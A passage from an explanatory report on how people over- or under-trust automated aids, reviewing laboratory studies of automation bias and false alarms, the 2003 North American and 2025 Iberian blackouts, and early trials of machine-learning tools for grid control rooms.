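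The students underestimated the monitor, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered that question after the flights, so the attitude may have caused the errors, or students who had relied on the monitor may have been accurately describing what they did.

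### Where attention goes

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The concept comes from separate research on people who monitor automatic equipment. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and most automation bias overlap because both result from where people direct their attention. An operator with several tasks tends to shift attention away from whatever the automation appears to be handling. The operator may then make an omission error if the automation misses something, or a commission error if it gives wrong advice. How far attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the aid.

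Alternatively, people may notice the evidence against the aid but give it too little weight. Showing on the screen how reliable each source is might help an operator who underrates a contradictory voltage reading, but it would not help one who never takes in the reading, even if it was displayed all along.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examined this in two experiments with a simulated process plant, the life-support system of a space capsule. In the first, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, passed a test, and returned on another day for five 40-minute blocks. They also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared. One group diagnosed every fault without help. The other three groups had an aid for three of the blocks. It gave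 one group a diagnosis, another a diagnosis with recommended actions, and the third a diagnosis with actions that it carried out once the student approved.

The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next one.

| Help available | Students who got that fault wrong |
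|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic actions | 5 of 14 |

A classifier that only displays a label resembles the aid in the second row. Leaving every action to the student did not prevent the bias in that experiment, and it probably would not on a grid either. The experiment is weaker evidence that the degree of automation makes no difference, because groups of 14 are too small to reveal a moderate difference. Manzey and colleagues themselves cite a study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder and a study of military-style command decisions by Rovira and colleagues. In both, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a specific action.

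### Opening a display without taking it in

Students in the simulation had to click on a reading to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each person had opened. While the aid was working correctly, students opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. They were most thorough with simple faults, at 97.6%. For the most complex faults, which also required them to operate the controls and watch the effect, they completed 91.1% of the steps. Students with the most automated aid skipped the most steps on these faults.

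Skipped checks explain only some of the errors. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped a necessary check, but the other eleven had opened every reading that contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

For the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues recruited 88 more engineering students and gave them all the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had checked and seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had skipped necessary checks. The other five had made them all, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the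 wrong diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and that student could not clearly say why. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to notice it. The sample was only four people, who may have filled gaps in their memory with what the diagnosis led them to expect. But the timings from the first experiment support this comparison, as does an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the indicator showing what their autopilot was doing and still misjudged its mode. Logging which windows operators open would therefore show whether they had looked at the evidence, but not whether they had understood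 it.

### One early failure and twenty correct diagnoses

The second experiment also tested how experience with an aid affects people. Half of the students saw the aid fail at the start of their session. After that, it gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that the researchers used as the test.

| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
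|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail early made students much less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis. Only 2 of 44 did so, compared with 9 of 44 who had never seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the common idea that complacency builds steadily as a machine keeps working, although a two-hour session cannot represent years on a control desk.

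Students' trust ratings also did not match their behaviour. Those who saw an early failure rated the aid as much less trustworthy. Their ratings recovered slowly as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they did not check it any less. In the longer sessions, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. This more thorough checking is also one reason to include deliberate errors in training.

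The rate at which people accept wrong diagnoses varies too much between experiments to apply any single figure safely to a control room. The rate was 43% in the first experiment. In the second, which used the same simulation and similar participants, it was 20% among students who had not seen the aid fail before. Two earlier studies by the same laboratory found rates of 21% and 75%. All of them found some automation bias, but the amount evidently depends on details such as the type of fault and the training.

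### Pilots, pairs and instructions to check

Professional experience does not remove this bias. In Sarter and Schroeder's study, pilots dealt with simulated ice on the wings or tail, some with an aid that identified where the ice was. Pilots with the aid made more correct decisions when its advice was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots without the aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit. Neither this study nor the others of pilots compared professionals with beginners on the same task, so professionals may still be less prone to the bias.

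Having a second person watch the instruments did not reduce errors in another of Skitka's experiments. In that experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with the same kind of monitor and again six opportunities for each type of error. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but only one flew. The other did multiplication problems as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. Professional pilots flying in pairs at NASA also showed automation bias, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

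People often put in less effort when they share a task, and the arithmetic must have taken up some of the second student's attention. Operators at a transmission desk also have their own calls and screens. Two people who see the same "normal" label may provide little more protection than one, unless one of them is specifically assigned to check it against something else.

Skitka also briefed students in three ways. Those told that they *could* verify the monitor's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average, and those told that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Explaining the two types of error and how to avoid them reduced the average to 2.59, still more than four in ten, but did not reduce omissions. Adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen did not help. The Berlin students had also heard an explicit warning to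 check. Telling operators in a procedure to verify the classifier's output is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

### Compliance and reliance

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an aid that is right. Joachim Meyer proposed in 2001 that trust in a warning system has two parts, compliance (acting when the system raises an alarm) and reliance (taking no action when it is silent). According to *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, compliance should depend on precision, the share of alarms that are real, and reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct.

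The invented grid classifier's alarms are much less reliable than its silences. Only 8.7% of its alarms are real, but 98,901 of its 98,906 silences in ten days (99.995%) are correct. An operator who followed this rule would treat each alarm with caution and feel almost entirely safe when there was none.

In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students used a warning light to help them sort items in a task resembling the control of a production line. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

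*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of 80 trials, the gauge went outside its safe range and they had to press a key. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, one had an aid that missed most failures, and one had an aid that raised many false alarms. Students knew whether their aid made errors and which kind.

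| Aid | Failures missed by the aid | False alarms | Average response time to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 1.91 s |

The two imperfect aids were each right in 48 of 80 trials, but the one that raised false alarms hurt performance more. Students using it took more than twice as long to respond to a real failure as students with no aid, and were worse at telling failures from normal operation. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so the delay probably came from checking the gauge first. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

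False alarms also affected reliance. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet even in trials with no alarm and no failure, they steered worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed most failures watched the gauge more closely, but they responded to its alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid.

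With eight students in each group and aids that were wrong 40% of the time, the experiment exaggerates what most operators would face. It also left open whether the pattern would persist with an aid that made both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students, who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. A red or green cue before each image indicated "threat" or "no threat". The researchers calculated how readily each person declared a threat:

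c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and a lower c means the person declares a threat more readily. Compliance is how much c falls after a red cue, and reliance is how much it rises after a green one, both measured against images with no cue.

When the share of correct green cues rose from 75% to 95%, compliance with the red cues did not change. But when the share of correct red cues rose from 75% to 95%, the students went from not relying on the green cues to clearly relying on them, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both cases. At 75%, they had in effect discarded good information because the same system had raised too many false alarms. Dixon and colleagues had suggested that false alarms do more harm than misses because they are easier to notice. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Wiczorek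 and colleagues told people after every image whether they had been right.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* partly contradicts these findings. Student pilots complied less as a traffic alert became more prone to false alarms, but they got better at the flying task they were doing at the same time. Perhaps they ignored the alerts and concentrated on flying, whereas Dixon's students kept checking. The drop in compliance is the more consistent finding. Whether false alarms also distract people from other work seems to depend on what that work is.

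Operators may also be more likely to overlook an aid's misses when those misses are rare. In Dixon's study, the miss-prone aid failed to report four failures in five, and students caught about 95% of the unreported failures. In Skitka's study, the monitor failed to announce only six events in a hundred, and students missed 41% of the unannounced events. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that people watch more closely for an error they see constantly. A good classifier would rarely miss an event, so its operators might overlook the misses it did make.

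### Crying wolf outside the laboratory

The "cry wolf" effect means that people respond late, or not at all, to true alarms because they have heard so many false ones. The evidence for it is weaker in real workplaces than in laboratories. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 real alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58% across control centres. More alerts went unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were common.

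Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They follow the traffic on radar themselves, so an alert mostly confirms what they already know. Grid operators are in a similar position when a classifier labels an event that also shows up in the voltages and breaker positions on their screens, but they are worse off when it detects something in fast measurements that they cannot read unaided. The alerts in this study were also right more than half the time, far more often than 8.7%.

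Alerts from systems in use can be much less precise than that. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them to be false.

Hospital staff appear to give more of their limited attention to urgent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 patient-monitor alarms in three Swedish hospitals. In the two busier ones, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity alarms within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour delayed the response to a high-severity alarm by one second, while only about five extra alarms an hour caused the same delay for a low-severity one. However,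 staff can press the button to confirm an alarm without attending to the patient, and the timings do not separate true alarms from false ones.

In interviews reported in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one intensive-care nurse described silencing, without checking, an alarm that had sounded for days. Another recalled a colleague who noticed a patient's sudden drop in blood pressure too late because somebody had silenced the alarm. These accounts show that such failures happen, but not how often.

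Research on tornado warnings is also divided, but it concerns the public, who have little practice in responding to warnings and no duty to do so. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes work by the economists Simmons and Sutter, who found more deaths and injuries in places with a higher recent rate of false warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-warning rate in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. Casualty records are more objective than people's accounts of their own behaviour, but they also depend on housing, the time of day and many other factors.

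### How many needless checks is a miss worth?

Ignoring an alarm is sometimes the right decision. Suppose that checking a false alarm costs an amount c, mostly in attention taken from other work. Checking a real one prevents a loss L, after subtracting the cost of the check itself. If p is the precision, checking pays on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

L / c > (1 − p) / p

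The invented classifier raises 9.5 real alarms and 99.9 false ones a day, so the right-hand side is 99.9 / 9.5, or about 10.5. An alarm is worth checking only if missing a real disturbance costs more than 10.5 times as much as a needless check. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for other alarms:

| Alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | A miss must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
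| All alarms from the invented classifier | 9.5 a day | 99.9 a day | 10.5 checks |
| Its stricter "alarm" grade | 8 a day | 10 a day | 1.25 checks |
| Its "warning" grade | 1.5 a day | 90 a day | 60 checks |
| West African conflict alerts | 2 in 11 months | 313 in 11 months | about 160 checks |
| "Attack" label, with one attack window a year | 0.95 a year | 36,500 a year | about 38,000 checks |

If a check takes two minutes, the threshold in the first row equals 21 minutes of an operator's time. A disturbance that could overload a line or cut off customers would surely do more harm than losing that time, so operators would be wrong to ignore this classifier altogether, even though nine in ten of its alarms are false. A collision between two airliners is far worse than spending time on 160 checks, so controllers should still look at every conflict alert.

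The losses from checking an alarm and from ignoring one both vary with the situation, however. Spending two minutes on a check does little harm on a quiet night but could do a great deal while another line is overheating. An operator may therefore be right to let a classifier alarm wait during a storm, even if they ought to check the same alarm an hour later. The loss from ignoring an alarm also depends on what else would reveal the problem. If ordinary alarms would alert the operator to nine in ten disturbances in time, the average loss falls to a tenth and the threshold rises from 10.5 to 105.

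Even when each check is worthwhile, an operator may not have time for all of them. At two minutes each, checking the classifier's 109 alarms a day would take over three and a half hours, or about 15% of one person's time around the clock. Checks for the "attack" label would take about 1,200 hours a year. Preventing one successful attack might well justify that time, but the work would suit a security team better than the person who also has to keep the lines within their limits.

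In Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiment, people who could not check their alarms acted on about 70% of them, although the alarms all looked the same. This is hard to justify, because acting on any one of these alarms has the same expected benefit and harm, so the best policy is to act on all of them or none. Acting on some can make sense while people are still learning how reliable the alarms are, but after that it means responding to some false alarms while still ignoring some correct ones.

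### Trust that pays on average

A similar calculation applies to advice. In the first Berlin experiment, students with an aid were right almost every time the aid was right, and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Students without one were right about 91% of the time. If q is the share of diagnoses that the aid gets wrong, people with the aid do better as long as

1 − 0.43q > 0.91

or when q is below about 21%. An aid that was wrong once in 19 faults therefore left them better off, errors of commission included. This assumes that every mistake costs the same, which is not true on a grid, where mistaking an attack for a fault may do more harm than several correct labels do good.

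The students who skipped checks had less reason to do so than that average suggests. Most checks took only a few clicks, and 18 correct diagnoses in a row could not show that checking was unnecessary, because an aid with an error rate of 15% would still have about one chance in twenty of producing such a run. However, Manzey and colleagues measured complacency against a standard of opening every necessary reading for every fault, without accounting for the time and effort this took. A person who opens 92% of those readings and spends the time saved on another urgent task may be doing nothing wrong.

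In experiments with newer AI models, people trusted the AI both too much and too little. Zhang and colleagues' participants did worse on the hard distorted photographs when they saw the classifier's single, usually wrong, answer than when they saw none. Participants in the 2026 study *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* were much less accurate than their AI and would have done better to accept all its answers. The same was true of the students who searched for digits with red and green cues, including those with the most accurate cues. People in these experiments found it hard to tell which answers to reject. None of them were operators, and they had no other instruments to consult, but the results are evidence against any general advice to trust AI less.

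Operators have the same difficulty when a classifier flags nothing. For the invented classifier, about one unflagged window in 20,000 contains a disturbance, so checking unflagged windows at random would be worthwhile only if missing a disturbance were nearly 20,000 times as bad as making an unnecessary check. An operator who leaves such windows alone is not complacent. But if a voltage alarm sounds while the classifier shows "normal", the chance of a disturbance is higher than one in 20,000, and an operator who clears the alarm because of the label has made the error that Mosier and Skitka described.

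## What have blackouts taught about people supervising automated grid systems?

Experiments on automation bias usually last a few hours, whereas operators work beside the same software for years and rarely see it fail badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves operators with the rarest and hardest cases and takes away the routine work that would have given them practice.

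### Less practice for harder cases

Bainbridge, writing mainly about process plants, argued that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for some years may be a beginner again when they have to take over from the automation. People who control a plant by hand also keep a mental picture of its current state. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build that picture, but an operator who steps in when something fails may have to act without it.

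Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it, so asking operators to watch more closely is not a solution. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but she asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice at taking over from it.

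Psychologists use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of taking over from automation. Endsley and Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task with a computer adviser that eventually failed. People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once they were on their own. The loss was smaller when they had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought this was probably because people process information less actively when they only watch.

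Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people performed better while the system worked, and their workload tended to fall. But they performed worse when it failed, and their situation awareness was also lower. The harm was most likely when automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

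A classifier that only labels events is on the safer side of that boundary. However, some of the Berlin students accepted a wrong diagnosis from such an aid, and a strict written procedure can require operators to act on a label. The meta-analysis covers laboratory tasks, so it cannot show how much skill a grid operator loses over ten years.

### The alarms that stopped at 14:14

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official account, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, centres on two control rooms. FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO, the Midwest's reliability coordinator, oversaw it. Both had lost the use of important software before the first critical line failed.

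| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland shuts down | FirstEnergy does not run a contingency analysis |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails |
| 14:54 | | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line trips | Neither control room notices |
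| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line trips | MISO sees an overload and calls FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line trips and stays out | A FirstEnergy operator reports the computer trouble at 15:42 |
| 16:04 | | MISO's tools are running automatically again |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins | |

MISO's trouble began with a wrong entry that listed an out-of-service line as in service, so its state estimator's model did not fit the readings. To find the fault, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst corrected the entry and had good results by 13:07, but then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped, and the model still showed it as in service. At 15:09, a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer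 working on the estimator that this line was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the estimator work on that assumption, until a call to the neighbouring coordinator established that the line was out.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing a single alarm. New data piled up behind it, and the control room received no more alarm sounds, messages or log entries. The system had no alarm to report this failure. The rest of the energy management system still collected valid readings and could operate equipment. An operator could have found an open breaker by opening the right display, but nobody knew that this was now the only way to find one.

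The investigators found no indication that anyone noticed the other signs of the failure. Once both servers had failed, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The paper charts in the reliability operator's room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last value received.

FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the servers had failed, because each failure automatically paged them, but they did not tell the operators. At 15:08 they restarted the main server. Its start-up checks showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed it, but the alarm software was still frozen. The staff first heard about the missing alarms at 15:42, when an operator told them that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". By then 88 minutes had passed since the last valid alarm. The operators decided against a full restart because the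 grid was precarious and they would have had even less information while the system was down.

### "Somebody else's problem"

During those 88 minutes, people outside the control room kept calling. At 14:32, the neighbouring company AEP reported that a line the two companies shared had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and its staff discussed the call with some concern at 14:51 but did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that without an alarm they saw no problem. A minute later, AEP dismissed its own fault recorder's reading as a "fluke".

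From 15:35, callers from two power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre reported voltage spikes or fault recorders going off. The operators began to think something was wrong, but assumed it was on the local distribution network or was "somebody else's problem". They started to recognise the emergency at about 15:45. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, by then the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

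Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, warn against judging operators in hindsight, when the calls look impossible to misread. They recommend asking what story the operators were constructing from the information they had. At 14:32, an operator who checked the line AEP was asking about would probably have found it connected, because it had already reclosed. That would have been consistent with the quiet alarm list. After 15:05, however, a similar check on the lines into Cleveland would have shown one of them open.

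The investigators blame the delay mostly on operators not sharing what they heard. The reliability operator sat across the hall from the transmission operators, each desk kept its own handwritten log, and the room had no wall map of the grid. No one saw all the strange calls together, so each was easy to dismiss.

The students in Skitka's experiments made similar errors of omission when their monitor failed to announce an event. But the students had gauges that they knew to be correct, while FirstEnergy's operators would have had to search through many displays. The operators also had no simulator training for emergencies and had never experienced a major disturbance. The blackout had physical causes too. Three of the lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, one of them while carrying only 44% of its rated load.

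The case also does not support having less software. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, which could have revealed the danger after the first line tripped. MISO's computers received the change in breaker positions at 15:05, but showed it as a breaker event, so operators had to look up which line it affected. The operators discovered the trip in a log that evening. A correct label naming the lost line might have helped them a great deal.

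### How suspicious is an hour of silence?

A screen without alarms may mean that the grid is healthy or that the monitor has failed. How well an operator can tell the difference depends on how often the monitor normally raises an alarm.

The invented classifier from earlier sections raises about 109 alarms a day, or 4.6 an hour. If alarms arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of none during a period is

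P(no alarms) = e^(−expected number of alarms)

If alarms arrive at random, on average once every 13 minutes, the chance of receiving none for an hour is e^(−4.6), or about 1%. The chance of receiving none for 88 minutes is about one in 800. An operator used to that rate would have good reason to suspect a fault after such a long gap.

If the company showed only the stricter grade of alarm, which sounds about 18 times a day, a working classifier would raise an average of 1.1 alarms in 88 minutes and would have about a 33% chance of raising none. A failed classifier would therefore look the same as a working one during an ordinary quiet period. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, which makes long silences even more common.

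Reducing false alarms makes each alarm more believable but also removes an accidental sign that the system is running. This is a small example of Bainbridge's argument about reliable automation. The company should still reduce false alarms, but it then needs another way to show that the classifier is working.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal raises the question of how much operators can do even when their screens work. The main technical source is an investigation by a 49-member panel of grid companies and regulators, summarised in the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies. The panel found no single cause. Voltage rose quickly, power stations disconnected to protect their equipment, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

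In the half hour before the Spanish blackout of 28 April 2025, operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs the country's transmission grid, were responding to swings in power and voltage. The swings began at 12:03, and the voltage at times moved by as much as 30 kilovolts on lines rated at 400. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes how the control room followed its prepared measures, such as connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. These stopped the swings but tended to raise the voltage. The operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage, because the swings had pulled it down. They started to reconnect the reactors when the voltage began to recover at 12:22.

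They also asked for a gas-fired power station in the south to start up, because such plants can adjust voltage continuously. The quickest suitable plant on offer needed an hour and a half and was due to reach its minimum output at 14:00. A Spanish government committee reports that ten units had been scheduled across the country for this kind of voltage control, but one in the south-west had broken down the evening before.

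At 12:30, voltages were rising but still within Spain's limits. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some disconnected below the required level. A voltage shown on the screen as within limits could therefore leave almost no margin before power stations began to trip.

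The control room has no measurements from small generators, including rooftop solar panels. At about 12:22, demand on the transmission grid appeared to rise by some 845 megawatts, but operators could not see why. Red Eléctrica later attributed nearly 700 megawatts of the increase to small generators that had reduced their output or disconnected.

The collapse then took less than a minute and a half, while the Australian specialist in the eye-tracking study needed two and a half minutes to investigate one line. Voltages began to climb at 12:32:00. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation offline. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16, and 928 more over the next two seconds. Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and the last connection to France failed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada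 transformer disconnected.

At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected. Operators had to switch the rest by hand and, according to ENTSO-E, could not do so in time. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically, which is sensible for an action that has to happen within seconds and would give people less to do in such an emergency. Automation also has to suit the event. The emergency schemes that cut off demand worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, and they could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage.

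It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2026) points out that, according to the panel's final report, every analysis showed the grid meeting its security criteria. The company has an interest in that reading, but the finding also reveals a weakness in the criteria, which mainly cover the loss of one piece of equipment at a time. A classifier trained to reproduce those analyses would probably have labelled the grid "secure" at 12:30. To do better, it would have needed training examples of fast voltage cascades, and Europe had never had a blackout of this kind before.

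### Less telephoning, more troubleshooting

Operators' work is changing even when nothing fails. In *Being in Control*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Svensson (2025) interviewed and surveyed operators and other specialists about this change. More variable generation has recently shifted operators' work from monitoring towards action, but respondents expect automation to reverse that shift, leaving operators more passive and less prepared for a system failure.

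In the Nordic countries, for example, operators balancing supply and demand have mostly called on one type of reserve power by telephone, but software is taking over the job. The trading period is also shrinking from an hour to 15 minutes, and the resulting 96 periods a day, up from 24, would be hard to manage by telephone. Operators told Svensson that they want more automation because the grid has become so complex, but their experience with earlier tools makes them doubt whether new ones will work.

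Svensson reports that skills may shift towards fixing software faults and understanding algorithms, while operators still have to know the physical equipment well enough to take over. Svensson also recommends regular training in manual operation, and expects companies to need new roles and larger IT departments. These are mostly expectations, so they do not measure how much skill operators have lost or how many people a control room will need. They do suggest that a company should be careful about assuming a classifier will reduce staffing, because people have to maintain it and practise working without it.

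FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the failed servers an hour before the operators understood that anything was wrong with their own system, so more IT specialists alone would not have helped. The two groups have to tell each other when a tool stops working, and somebody on shift has to know which functions the operators lose when it does.

Greitzer and Podmore draw on research showing that experts recognise a familiar kind of situation, think of a plausible response early, and watch for details that do not fit. They rarely compare a list of options. Operators need practice to learn to recognise these situations. If software handles most of the ordinary disturbances, new operators will get less of that practice on the job and will need a simulator to provide it.

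Greitzer and Podmore tested a way to assess such training. During a simulated exercise in restoring a grid after a blackout, they used the operators' conversations to judge their situation awareness at each point. The exercise showed that the method was workable, but not that it made operators better. A company could use the method in exercises where the classifier fails, because the conversations would show whether operators had noticed the failure or only followed the procedure by luck.

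### A heartbeat, a timestamp and a second source

Both control rooms used conventional software, so neither blackout shows how operators would supervise a machine-learning classifier. But almost any monitoring program could fail the way FirstEnergy's did, and three precautions against that failure apply directly to classifiers.

One safeguard is a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows a program is working. A heartbeat that only checked whether programs were running would have missed the fault on FirstEnergy's restarted server, where the alarms stayed frozen. A better test for a classifier would send a recorded disturbance, marked as a test, through the software every ten minutes and check that the correct label appeared on the operator's screen. Engineers should choose a recording that the classifier always recognises, so that a failed test points to a software fault rather than to one of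 the 5% of disturbances the classifier normally misses.

A separate computer should run the heartbeat test and raise an alarm if the test fails. In 2003 the alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup server, and that server failed 13 minutes later. A heartbeat test running on the same servers could have stopped along with the alarms it was supposed to check.

The screen should also show the age of the data behind each label, based on the time of the newest measurement. The time of the last screen redraw can keep updating even when the data is old, much as FirstEnergy's charts kept scrolling. If readings normally arrive every few seconds, the label could turn grey once the newest is 15 seconds old. The screen should also show a date for the grid layout that the classifier assumes. MISO's estimator had fresh measurements but failed because its model still included a line that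 had tripped.

Operators also need evidence that does not pass through the classifier. AEP's equipment at the far end of the shared line was a good source because it did not depend on FirstEnergy's computers. But outside reports can be wrong. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault but named the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing on the line they named. A conflicting report is therefore a reason to check the breaker positions and readings directly, whichever source turns out to be right.

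These precautions work best against a program that stops completely. A classifier can also fail partially. For example, it might recognise short circuits as well as before but miss a new kind of attack, while its heartbeat signal stays regular and its data stays fresh. Replaying one recording for each class would catch some partial failures, but only for the kinds of event that engineers had already recorded.

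## What happened when operators tried these tools?

Researchers have run only a few trials of how operators supervise AI tools in control rooms or realistic simulators, often with students or engineers in place of operators. The tools tended to help people deal with simple problems faster. But researchers rarely made the software give wrong answers deliberately, so it is hard to tell how often an operator would catch one.

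### A neural network that recommended too many power cuts

The most detailed grid trial took place in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT). ACAT suggests a remedy when contingency analysis shows that losing a line or transformer would push the grid outside its limits.

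The developers built the software by simulating many patterns of load and generation on one grid, finding the violations in each, and training a neural network on the results. When a new problem arises, the software compares the grid's present state with known stable states and works out a series of steps to reach one of them. The network checks whether those steps would cause new violations, and the software then displays the steps as text on a large monitor.

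*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time operation well. The pandemic had made working operators very hard to recruit. ACAT was also an early prototype, at technology readiness level 3 out of 9, and its developers had trained it on only one grid layout.

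After a day of training, the engineer worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid with 118 buses, with and without ACAT. The engineer never saw the same scenario twice in one day, and could test a remedy on a copy of the grid, in "study mode", before applying it to the simulated live system. The researchers logged each action, recorded the engineer's heartbeat with a chest harness, and asked about workload and trust after every trial.

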